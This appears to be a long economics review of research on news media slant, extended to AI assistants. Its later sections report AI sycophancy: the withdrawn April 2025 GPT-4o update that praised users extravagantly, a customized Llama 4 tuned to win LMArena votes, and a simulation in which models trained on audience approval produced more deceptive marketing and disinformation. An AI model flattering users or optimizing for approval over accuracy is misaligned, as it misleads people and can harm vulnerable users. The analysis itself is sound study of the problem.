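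This is a pandering equilibrium. Readers would be better off if every newspaper were honest, but if readers expected honesty, ordinary newspapers would again gain by slanting. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that where excellent newspapers are rare, ordinary ones would also earn higher profits if they were required to report honestly, because readers would pay more for accurate news.

#### Later evidence and competing papers

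Slanting becomes riskier if readers sometimes learn the truth afterwards, for instance from official job figures. A paper that turns out to be wrong must be ordinary, so its reputation falls to zero. One that was right has a 100/(100 + 80), or 56%, chance of being excellent. If an ordinary paper shares its readers' initial belief and has found no new jobs, its finding is right in 24 cases out of 38, or 63%. The table gives this paper's reputation when readers expect it to be honest.

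| What the paper prints | Reputation if the truth stays hidden | Average reputation if the truth comes out |
|---|---|---|
| New jobs (slanted) | 53% | 20% |
| No new jobs (honest) | 44% | 35% |

Slanting raises the paper's reputation by 9 points if the truth stays hidden and lowers it by 15 if the truth comes out. If future profits rise in proportion to reputation, honesty is more profitable once readers learn the truth in more than about 38% of cases.

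Rival papers can supply these checks. Suppose each independent rival has a 20% chance of reaching a given reader with the correct story. Two rivals would reach her 36% of the time and three would reach her 49% of the time, which is enough to keep the first paper honest. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the rivals know the truth by then and print it to protect their own reputations. Papers with a common owner don't correct each other if readers judge them together, because a correction would damage both, so ten such papers may be no better than one.

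Gentzkow and Shapiro support the role of later evidence with weather and sports forecasts, which readers can soon check. When American forecasters gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 20% of the time. The *New York Times* sports editor did not favour the city's two football teams overall between 1994 and 2000, although local fans would presumably have liked that. *Boston Globe* writers favoured their home team more than the average team, but not more than every other team.

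The evidence on competition is weaker. During the 2000 presidential campaign, across 58 American television markets, local stations divided speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore more equally in markets where more stations broadcast news. Those markets may have differed in other ways, and equal speaking time doesn't show that the coverage was accurate.

### Enjoyment or trust?

The two explanations are hard to tell apart by watching what people read. In a 2002 survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, against less than 15% of liberals. The pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. People may say they believe a source because they enjoy it, or they may choose it because they believe it. In a well-known experiment, people rated studies of the death penalty as better done when the results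 matched their views. Psychologists often treat this as evidence of a taste for confirmation, but Gentzkow and Shapiro note that people who reason correctly from different starting beliefs would also rate the studies differently.

In a tribute to Gentzkow, Shleifer later called the rival assumption "more subtle, and perhaps more plausible" than his own (Shleifer (2015), in *Matthew Gentzkow, Winner of the 2014 Clark Medal*). Researchers could test the two assumptions directly by giving readers reliable evidence of how accurate each source has been. Readers who chose an agreeable source because they trusted it should switch to the more accurate one, while those who enjoyed the agreement should stay.

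The two explanations can lead to opposite policies. In the early 2000s, American officials wanted to counter what they saw as anti-American bias on the Arabic television network Al Jazeera. Gentzkow and Shapiro recommended more competition from other news sources in local languages, which could expose errors and discipline the existing stations. Mullainathan and Shleifer warned that new entrants might push Al Jazeera to more extreme positions as it tried to set itself apart.

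Published accuracy records, fact-checks and independently owned rivals should all reduce slant if newspapers slant their reports to win readers' trust. If they do it because readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, these remedies will do little unless they also make readers mind slant more. Competition may not help even readers who want the truth. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) describes a model in which readers wrongly think themselves unbiased and so assume that like-minded reporters are unbiased too. More competition can then leave them with more slanted and less informative news.

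Gentzkow and colleagues also discuss a less troubling reason for preferring a like-minded source. Suppose a woman would open a café if it had at least a 40% chance of success, and she wants a simple yes or no from an adviser. An adviser who approves only plans with at least a 70% chance would reject many that she would want to try. A bolder adviser would serve her better, even though more of the approved plans would fail. She wants advice that fits her attitude to risk, but she doesn't want the adviser to misstate the odds. More competition generally helps people like her because they are more likely to find an adviser who suits them.

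### From newspapers to assistants

A user who asks an assistant about her café plan resembles both kinds of reader. She may enjoy hearing that the plan is good, and if she already thinks so, an assistant that agrees may also seem more competent to her. Later evidence should matter here as it does for newspapers. A programmer soon sees whether the code runs, but the café owner waits months to learn whether her plan works, and if the café fails she may blame the rent or the weather instead of the advice. If trust is the main cause of slant, slant should be weakest in programming and strongest in personal advice and political questions.

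In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) apply the idea of reputation to chatbots. In their model, a person compares two chatbots' answers and picks the chatbot she thinks is better informed. One chatbot knows the truth and the other can only guess, while she knows just enough to rule some answers out. In the equilibrium that serves her best, the informed chatbot tells the truth. This equilibrium requires her to tend to favour the answer that seemed less plausible beforehand when both answers fit what she knows. If she chose at random, the uninformed chatbot would do better by keeping to safe answers. Real users may lean the other way. Hörner and Onuchic cite an experiment in which people judged politically congenial news more likely to come from a truthful source.

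Gentzkow and Shapiro show that printing one edition for everyone can keep a newspaper honest. If half its readers expect one answer and half expect the opposite, a report that raises its reputation with one half lowers it equally with the other, so the paper has no reason to slant. The same market can also end up with two papers that each slant towards their own side. This can happen without price competition, so it could happen among free AI assistants too. But an assistant that can tell what each user believes doesn't need to choose a side, because it can agree with both halves of its audience in separate conversations.

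Current AI assistants already favor users' existing views to some degree. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's initial leaning.

Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula suggests that if two companies could fit every answer to the user's belief, they would compete for each user much as two newspapers compete for readers who all agree. Each user would get the slant she likes best, which is milder than the slant of polarized newspapers. With both weights at 1 and data of 0, the most optimistic user would get an answer of 0.5 instead of the 0.75 that a polarized newspaper would print, and a user in the middle would get no slant.

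However, she would lose the benefit of comparing sources. Two newspapers slant in opposite directions because they serve different readers, but two assistants that both know she wants to open a café would both slant towards the café, and she would learn no more from the pair than from the less slanted one. To get an independent opinion, she would have to hide her view, perhaps by asking about the plan as if it were a stranger's.

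Other people can't easily correct the slant for her either. Anyone can buy a newspaper and point out what it omits, and a competing paper has good reason to do so. A rival AI company never sees the answer the café owner received unless she shows it to someone or pastes it into the rival's assistant. Outsiders can still measure a political lean that an assistant shows to everyone. To find a slant that changes with the user, they have to ask the assistant the same question many times while pretending to hold different views.

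## What happened in newspapers and cable news

A newspaper prints the same text for everyone in its city, so researchers can measure its slant without any data from the company and compare that slant with its buyers' politics. This makes the press a good place to test the two newspaper models. Both predict that people prefer like-minded news and that newspapers supply it, but their predictions differ on how another competitor affects accuracy.

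### Newspapers follow their readers

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured the slant of 433 American daily newspapers by comparing their language with that of members of Congress. In Congress in 2005, Republicans called the federal tax on the assets of the dead the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro picked the 1,000 phrases that best separated the parties and measured how members' use of each phrase varied with the vote for George W. Bush in their constituencies. They then used the phrases in a newspaper's news pages to estimate how Republican its constituency would be if the paper were a member of Congress. The *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", compared with 1.3 times as often in the more conservative *Washington Times*.

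The index ranks newspapers from left to right but doesn't measure how far any of them departs from the truth. It is also noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro tested it on members of Congress, only 37% of the variation in scores reflected real political differences.

Gentzkow and Shapiro tested whether readers care about slant by comparing a newspaper's sales in different zip codes of the same city or county. Because every zip code gets the same paper, a difference in sales between Republican and Democratic neighbourhoods is evidence of what readers prefer. Across 290 newspapers, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in zip codes whose residents donated more often to Republicans, and left-leaning papers sold relatively worse there. They estimated that an average paper would lose about 18% of its variable profit if it moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant, though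 the margin of error was wide.

Newspapers seem to have known this, since the average paper scored 0.47 on the index and the most profitable score was 0.46. Differences in readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in slant between papers in the same state. Differences between owners explained 4%, which Gentzkow and Shapiro could not distinguish from zero. Papers with the same owner resembled each other, but mostly because owners tend to buy papers in similar places. Both percentages would be larger if the index were less noisy.

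A conservative newspaper might also make its city more conservative, which would produce the same pattern. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of a city's politics that church attendance predicts, since a newspaper is unlikely to affect how often people go to church. The result hardly changed.

Only a few of these newspapers had a rival in the same city, so although the study is good evidence that newspapers cater to readers, it provides little evidence about competition. Even a newspaper without a local rival slants towards its readers, as it does in both models.

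### What a second newspaper added

In *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014) studied 1,910 American towns and cities in 1924. At least one daily paper operated in 950 of them, and 338 had two or more. Most papers had declared a party affiliation at some point, so they counted a city's press as diverse if it included at least one Republican and one Democratic paper.

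Many second newspapers to open in a city seem to have chosen the party that the first had not. A city whose first paper was Republican probably had more Republican readers, which should have made a second Republican paper much more likely. To measure this effect, Gentzkow and colleagues looked at second papers in similar-sized cities 100 to 400 kilometres away, which had similar politics but were too distant to compete. Those papers were Republican 64% of the time if the first paper in the original city was Republican, and 31% of the time if it was Democratic, so regional politics alone produced a gap of 33 points. Within a single city, where the two papers did compete, the second was Republican 51% of the time if the first was Republican and 48% of the time if it was Democratic, a gap of only 3 points.

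Gentzkow and colleagues then fitted a model of the whole market to these data. The model predicted 143 cities with papers from both parties. That number fell to 68 when each paper chose its party as if it had no rivals, and rose to 211 when papers ignored the politics of local readers. In the model, competition therefore increased the political variety of papers, and catering to the local majority reduced it.

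They also simulated other market arrangements. The table gives benefits and profits in 1924 dollars per household per year. The benefit to readers is what the papers were worth to them beyond the price, and the total includes advertisers' profits.

| Arrangement | Cities with papers from both parties | Benefit to readers | Newspaper profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing papers | 143 | 3.44 | 0.41 | 4.24 |
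| Papers agree on subscription prices | 157 | 2.98 | 0.42 | 3.69 |
| Papers agree on advertising rates | 225 | 4.46 | 0.44 | 4.90 |
| One owner for all papers in a city | 62 | 2.63 | 0.86 | 3.49 |

A single owner would earn about twice the profit of competing papers, mainly by opening fewer papers and charging more. Readers and society were better off with competition. The best result came when papers competed for readers but not over advertising rates. Each reader then brought in more advertising money, so papers cut subscription prices and more papers could survive.

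Competition still produced too little diversity. With the same number of papers, a planner who cared only about the total in the table would have chosen 175 diverse cities instead of 143, because a paper that offers a different view can't capture its full value to readers. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, by contrast, competing papers take positions that are too far apart. The 1924 data record only each paper's party, so they can't show how extreme it was.

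In the simulated market, about 22% of households lived in a city with papers from both parties, but only 2.9% read one of each. Mullainathan and Shleifer seem to have been right that their conscientious reader, who learns the truth by comparing slanted papers, is rare.

### More newspapers, fewer journalists

A new competitor can also reduce the amount of news. Cagé (2017), in *Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition*, followed 287 French local dailies from 1944 to 2014 and compared counties where a paper opened with similar counties where none did. The existing papers lost nearly 20% of their circulation and between 19% and 35% of their journalists. The total number of journalists in the county did not rise. Some had moved to the new paper and covered much the same events as their former colleagues.

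In data from 2005 to 2012, an additional newspaper was associated with a 9% to 13% drop in the share of space given to hard news, meaning public affairs. Turnout in mayoral elections fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each additional newspaper.

The published version of the study, *Media competition, information provision and political participation* (Cagé, 2019), found that in recent decades the losses were greater in counties where people were alike, while counties with more varied populations saw little effect. If everyone wants the same kind of paper, a newcomer mostly takes readers from existing papers, leaving each paper with less money for its newsroom. More varied tastes allow a newcomer to find readers whom the existing papers served badly.

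Evidence from Italy points the other way. In *Meet the Press*, Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio (2014) studied medium-sized and large cities between 1993 and 2010. They found that new newspapers raised turnout in municipal elections and made city governments more efficient, and that the benefit was not limited to a city's first paper. Together, the French and Italian results show that no simple rule predicts whether another competitor leaves citizens better or worse informed.

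### Cable news and political polarization

Gentzkow and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the opening or closing of a partisan newspaper did not, on average, change how people voted. Television seems to have had more influence. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) estimated the effect of Fox News, a conservative American channel, using accidental differences in how cable companies numbered their channels.

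Viewers watch low-numbered channels more. Fox News and its rival MSNBC started in the mid-1990s, when cable companies were adding many new channels and often gave each one the next free number. Fox could therefore be on channel 25 in one town and channel 65 in a similar town for reasons unrelated to politics. Martin and Yurukoglu found that Fox's number did not predict how a county had voted in 1996, before Fox could have had much influence. Local satellite subscribers, who had a different, nationwide list of channels, also did not watch more Fox where its cable number was lower.

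A one-standard-deviation drop in Fox News's channel number added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week. That extra viewing raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched more because of the lower number. The estimate for MSNBC was close to zero but imprecise.

Martin and Yurukoglu then estimated that if cable companies had not carried Fox at all, the Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000 and 6.34 points lower in 2008, when Fox had about twice as many viewers and a more conservative slant. The 2000 estimate is close to the result of an older study that compared towns with and without Fox. The 2008 estimate is less certain because it uses the effect of a few extra minutes of viewing to predict the effect of removing the whole channel.

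#### How much polarization?

People who prefer like-minded news can end up in a loop. They choose a channel near their own views, watching it moves their views closer to the channel's, and they then like it more. Martin and Yurukoglu simulated this loop for 10,000 viewers over ten years. Two new clusters of opinion appeared, one on the left and one on the right, and a standard index of polarization rose by about 2.5%.

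The simulated rise in polarization is at least as large as the rise in a long-running survey of the American public over a decade, so cable news may explain much of the public's change. But the rise in the survey was so small that it could have been chance. Polarization among the simulated viewers would have had to increase by nearly 60% to match that of the House of Representatives.

When Martin and Yurukoglu removed viewers' preference for like-minded news from the simulation, the two clusters did not form and extreme views became less common, because viewers also heard from the other side. Slanted channels therefore polarized people only when they chose channels that matched their opinions.

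#### Why were the channels so far apart?

MSNBC had no obvious lean for its first ten years, then moved left from about 2006. This fits the prediction that rivals take different positions to avoid competing directly. But Martin and Yurukoglu also found that Fox, MSNBC and CNN would each have attracted the most viewing near the political centre. Fox could have gained an average of 35 minutes of viewing per week by moving left in 2008.

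Fox's actual position was close to the one that would win the most votes for Republican candidates, which suggests that its owner may have cared about politics as well as profit. But the position may also have been profitable, because Fox earned 64% of its 2015 revenue from fees paid by cable companies, and a smaller but more devoted audience might let it charge them more. The ratings data can't separate the two explanations. At most, Fox is one exception to the finding, based on hundreds of newspapers, that owners matter little.

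Concentrated ownership would have carried a larger political risk. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that in 2008 CNN could have moved the vote by up to 19 points if it had switched from the slant that would help Democrats most to the one that would help Republicans most. They estimated that a single owner of all three channels could have moved it by 29 points.

### Do people want accuracy or confirmation?

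People may prefer like-minded news because they enjoy it or because they trust it more. *The Demand for News* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2024) tested these explanations by changing what people knew about a newspaper's honesty.

In one experiment, researchers told American voters about an official report that a Democratic plan for a $15 hourly minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. Half the participants then learned that the *Boston Herald* had printed both figures, and half learned that it had printed only the job losses. Both statements were true, because the paper had run both kinds of article on different days. Participants could then sign up for a weekly newsletter of the paper's articles. In a separate test, people who signed up were also willing to pay more for newspaper subscriptions.

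A second experiment used a Republican health-care plan and reversed the slant. Some participants learned that the *Herald* had reported how many people would lose insurance but not how much the government would save. About 5,000 people took part in the two experiments. When the paper had reported both figures, between 18% and 19% of those who disliked the direction of the slant signed up. The table shows how one-sided reporting changed sign-ups, in percentage points.

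| Voters | Slant to the right | Slant to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | −8.6 | −2.6 (could be chance) |
| Trump voters | +0.5 (could be chance) | −5.2 |

Both groups of voters rated the one-sided paper as less accurate, even when the slant favoured their own party. They did not turn away from slant in both directions, so they cared about more than accuracy. But they also did not prefer a paper slanted their way to a balanced one, as they should have if they cared only about having their views confirmed. Chopra and colleagues estimate that the two motives matter about equally.

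The experiments involved one newspaper and one missing fact at a time, so the equal split may not hold elsewhere. They do suggest that information about accuracy has a limited effect, since it turned readers away from a source that slanted against them but did much less to weaken their loyalty to one that slanted in their favour.

### Online news

*News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) reviews what has changed since news moved online. The publisher of a printed paper knew how many copies it sold, but the publisher of a website can see which articles each reader opens. It can then change the selection of stories or their headlines, and generative AI lets it rewrite the articles themselves. Outlets also have less of a single position than they once did. In one study the review describes, differences between articles from the same outlet accounted for about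 two thirds of the variation in slant among online news articles in 2019.

Capozza and colleagues argue that clicks can be a poor guide to what readers value. When a news site asked readers to subscribe at roughly random moments, they were far more willing to pay for investigative journalism than their reading habits suggested. In another experiment, the Facebook pages people followed were more extreme and less reliable than the ones they said they wanted. Some had not updated their choices, and others had misjudged which sources were reliable. When researchers asked them to choose again, they moved to less slanted sources. A company that watches only clicks could therefore supply more slant than its readers want, even if none of them complain.

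The evidence on whether personalized feeds polarize people is mixed. In 2020, researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not become consistently less polarized. In a later experiment on X, turning the algorithm on moved users towards conservative positions, and turning it off did not move them back, partly because they still followed accounts the algorithm had led them to.

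Capozza and colleagues conclude that the effect of more competition on slant depends on whether readers value accuracy and can check it. The newsletter experiments suggest that readers value accuracy, though not above everything else. Their ability to check it is limited. The review cites surveys of 15,000 Americans in which 47% confidently picked the true version of a major political story over an invented one, 3% confidently picked the invented version, and the other half were unsure.

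### How the predictions fared

As predicted, people preferred like-minded news in both newspapers and television, and local newspapers catered to that preference. Rivals also set themselves apart, as the models of differentiation predict. Mullainathan and Shleifer's claim that competing outlets become more extreme than any of their readers has much less support. By 2008, Fox was to the right of the median Republican voter, but many voters were still further right.

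The central disagreement between the two newspaper models remains open. Counts of political phrases, party labels and votes don't measure accuracy, so none of these studies shows directly whether a new rival made reports more truthful. Cagé's measure of the amount of hard news comes closest, but a newspaper can print less hard news and still report it accurately.

### How AI assistants differ from the press

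These findings carry over to AI assistants only in part, because four features of the AI market are different.

Conversations with assistants are private. To study how an assistant caters to its users the way Gentzkow and Shapiro studied newspapers, researchers would need the company's conversation records and some measure of each user's politics.

Users can sometimes check an assistant's answers. Unlike newspaper readers, they can also ask what was left out, what the opposing case is, or where a number came from. For someone who wants accuracy, one assistant may therefore be more useful than one newspaper. Users who are content with the first answer don't get this benefit.

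An assistant can tailor each answer at almost no cost, so unlike a newspaper, it need not choose between Democrats and Republicans. It might also polarize people differently. In Martin and Yurukoglu's simulation, channels with fixed positions pulled viewers towards those positions. An assistant that merely adopts each user's view has no position of its own to pull users towards, but it can make them more confident in what they already believe, and it removes the moderating effect of hearing the other side.

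Training a leading AI model costs far more than opening a local newspaper, so few companies can do it. If their users want much the same thing, Cagé's results suggest that each additional company could leave the others with less money to spend on quality. But a company that only wants to offer a new personality can do so cheaply by renting an existing model and writing its own instructions for it. Users could then choose among dozens of personalities that are built on the same few models and have those models' errors.

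## Choosing models by user approval: the April 2025 ChatGPT update

AI companies can test a personality on some users before releasing it to everyone. In an A/B test, the company gives random groups of users different versions of an assistant and compares how the groups behave. In April 2025, OpenAI used such a test to choose an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users in the test liked the chosen version, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of releasing it to everyone, after complaints about its flattery.

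Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from two accounts. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### How OpenAI chose version HH

Engineers built many versions of the update, each trained slightly differently. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks users give replies. Others aimed to improve ChatGPT's memory of users and give it fresher data. OpenAI says that each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

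Suppose, for example, that the main signal takes two points off a reply for unearned praise. If the thumbs signal adds one point for the same praise, training still discourages it. If the thumbs signal adds three, training encourages it, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

OpenAI gave small groups of users the handful of versions that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had arranged in early 2023 for the company to track usage. Some colleagues asked at the time why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success.

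In a final check, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked with HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's account and the *Times*'s differ on how clearly staff identified the problem. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the *Times* that the team set up an internal discussion channel about sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had identified the problem as sycophancy before the release but had not measured it.

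OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy, although its Model Spec told models to avoid it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test scores and user approval against the impressions of a few experts, and it released the version called HH. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks most AI developers would find this choice hard because their work trains them to trust measurements over gut feelings.

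### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea "has potential".

By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. That night it reworded the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined HH's training concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

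OpenAI promised to give far more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also said it would test new models for sycophancy and let concerns about personality block a release, even when the A/B results were good. Letting such concerns block a release would have changed the decision about HH, since the experts had already raised one. Long-term satisfaction may be a weaker safeguard, since users' ratings in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study never reflected the drawbacks of the affirming assistant.

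### Why selecting on approval produces flattery

A company can end up with a flattering model without wanting one. Suppose a version's approval in a test depends on how useful its replies are and how much they flatter. Candidate versions differ in both by accident, and the company sees only total approval and picks the version with the highest. If usefulness and flattery contribute equally to the differences in approval, on average half of the winner's lead over the typical candidate comes from flattery.

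The share grows if the company first removes the less useful candidates. Let U be the spread (standard deviation) in approval due to usefulness and F the spread due to flattery. If both follow bell curves and are unrelated, the share of the winner's lead that comes from flattery is

F² / (F² + U²)

This is 50% when F and U are both 1. It rises to 80% if the earlier tests leave only candidates of similar usefulness, so that U falls to 0.5. Similarly, OpenAI's users compared only versions that had already done well on tests of intelligence, so personality may have accounted for much of the remaining difference in approval.

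The A/B test was also a poor check on the training, because both relied on users' immediate reactions. OpenAI says it compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in these tests, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks by flattering people would therefore do well in the test too.

Small increases in flattery can also add up. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each update starts from the version that won the last comparison and adds a little flattery, the total keeps growing even though no single comparison looks alarming. OpenAI did not announce HH in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

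Averages can also hide serious harm to a small number of people. After August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users. If a new version made all seven worse but pleased everyone else slightly more, its average approval would rise.

Some observers suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. Lambert disagrees and blames an error in training and testing. People who shape models' behaviour at several AI companies told him that keeping users engaged was not among their concerns. Their account is compatible with the reporting on HH, because the company could have chosen HH partly on the basis of daily use even if the engineers who trained it were not aiming for that.

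OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to ChatGPT when it is useful. Many surely do, such as programmers who use it to fix their code, but the count of daily users also includes any lonely person who might return because ChatGPT agrees with her.

### Market failure or market correction?

The rollback is good evidence that users can punish flattery. OpenAI wanted to please users, found that it had misjudged what they liked, and withdrew the update within days. The update was therefore a mistake and not part of a pandering equilibrium, since OpenAI gained by withdrawing it unilaterally.

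Users corrected the flattery under unusually favourable conditions. It was blatant and appeared overnight, so people could compare ChatGPT with the assistant they had used the day before. They could also post its replies for others to ridicule. A slow increase over several updates would not allow such a clear comparison, and few people post the private advice they receive about a marriage or an illness.

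The rollback was a limited correction because OpenAI restored GG, the version released in late March, which it also considered too flattering. After the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore returned to GG, and the public protest did not force OpenAI to withdraw it too.

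The earlier worked example of delayed harm would predict this. If a company in that example overshoots from 0.6, the level users like best, to 0.9, perceived value drops from 0.18 to 0.135 and users complain. The company gains by going back to 0.6 but has no reason to continue to 0.2, the level that is best for users. The example fits HH only if users in the A/B test reacted to their first impressions and had not yet tired of the praise. The small test group may also have differed from the users who complained.

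It is harder to establish whether GG did lasting harm. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some of the conversations began before HH existed. These cases, several of which led to lawsuits, are reason for concern, but there is no comparison group to show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

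It is also uncertain how much competition contributed to the correction. Neither account reports that users switched to Gemini or Claude during those days, and a company with no rivals might also have reversed an update that embarrassed it. A monopolist that trained on thumbs-up clicks and chose versions by user approval could also have made the original mistake of releasing HH.

#### The "Code Orange" memo

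In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model, which was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold, and many who were attached to GPT-4o protested against losing it.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people who had access to it, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with several goals, including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

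The memo shows that managers thought a less validating assistant was slowing their growth while rivals were gaining. It doesn't prove that they were right. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides candour, and a target of 5% more users isn't evidence that users had left. A company can also try to meet such a target with better answers or new features.

OpenAI responded partly by offering more variety. Altman said that the company had reduced the serious mental health risks and that ChatGPT could again act like a friend. Users could now choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This lets one company occupy several points on the line of tastes, which helps users who know they want criticism. It does little for someone who picks the friendly version for companionship and later asks it about her business plan.

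### Llama 4 and the vote-based ranking

OpenAI tested versions of ChatGPT on its own customers. Companies can also test models on Chatbot Arena, a public website run by Arena (called LMArena in 2025). A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests. Journalists, investors and developers follow the ranking, so a high place is good advertising.

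In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, and reported that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. That placed it just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The downloadable version was different. LMArena said in a statement reposted by the programmer Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the tested model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the tested model's contests, in which the model's answers were longer than usual, heavily formatted and full of emoji. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

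Meta had also privately tested 27 versions in the period before the launch, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Many of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. The paper argues that a company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will look better than it is. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, some would score higher than others by luck.

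LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts this advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 51.6%. The advantage disappears as new votes come in, but versions also differ in how much voters really like them, and those differences last. LMArena considers this good because its site helps companies find their best model, but users benefit only if voters prefer the answers that serve users best.

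#### What voters reward

Arena voters seem to like enthusiasm. In *Sentiment Control*, Arena used an AI model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and mildly negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, though only 54% of the time, probably because some voters ask a chatbot to make fun of them. When Arena adjusted statistically for tone, emoji and formatting, Meta's experimental model fell in the ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways, and they weren't necessarily sycophantic.

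Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used votes from the same site to estimate how much people value different traits. Voters preferred a positive tone and strongly disliked answers that were negative or tentative. A company that chooses models by these votes has some reason to make its model sound more certain than it should.

Caoui then estimated how much newer models had benefited users between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater capability accounted for 61% of the gain for the average user and 71% for coding. For practical guidance, 44% to 47% of the gain came from traits such as tone, readability and formatting. These traits therefore mattered more for practical guidance than for coding, where users can more easily check the answer. Because the method counts whatever voters like as a benefit, it would also count harmful flattery.

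#### What the ranking changed

Arena has since tightened its rules. Since September 2025, if a model was first tested anonymously, Arena has marked its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Companies may still try several versions in private.

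These rules make it hard to repeat what Meta did, but a company can still tune a model to please voters if it releases that model. An optional ranking introduced in July 2026 goes further by combining votes with checks of factual claims, which count for 25% by default. After checking more than two million claims, Arena found only a weak link between how much people liked a model and how accurate it was. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as accuracy counted for more. This may have little to do with flattery, since a long answer can impress voters and also contain more errors. A fact-check would also miss flattery such as calling a weak business plan brave.

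### Training on approval in a simulation

HH and Llama 4 were real products, so the effect of seeking approval is hard to separate from everything else that went into them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) isolated this effect in a simulation. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, advertise products, write statements for election candidates and turn news articles into social media posts. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

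For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, then simulated 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the first model to imitate the message that the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the comments, so that it could learn why the simulated people preferred a message. They compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to check for false or harmful content.

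In the study's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. Each of these pairs combines results from different models or training methods. The table below instead pairs results from the same model, using the second training method throughout. A win rate of 50% means the simulated audience liked the trained and original models equally.

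| Task | Model | Win rate of trained model | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
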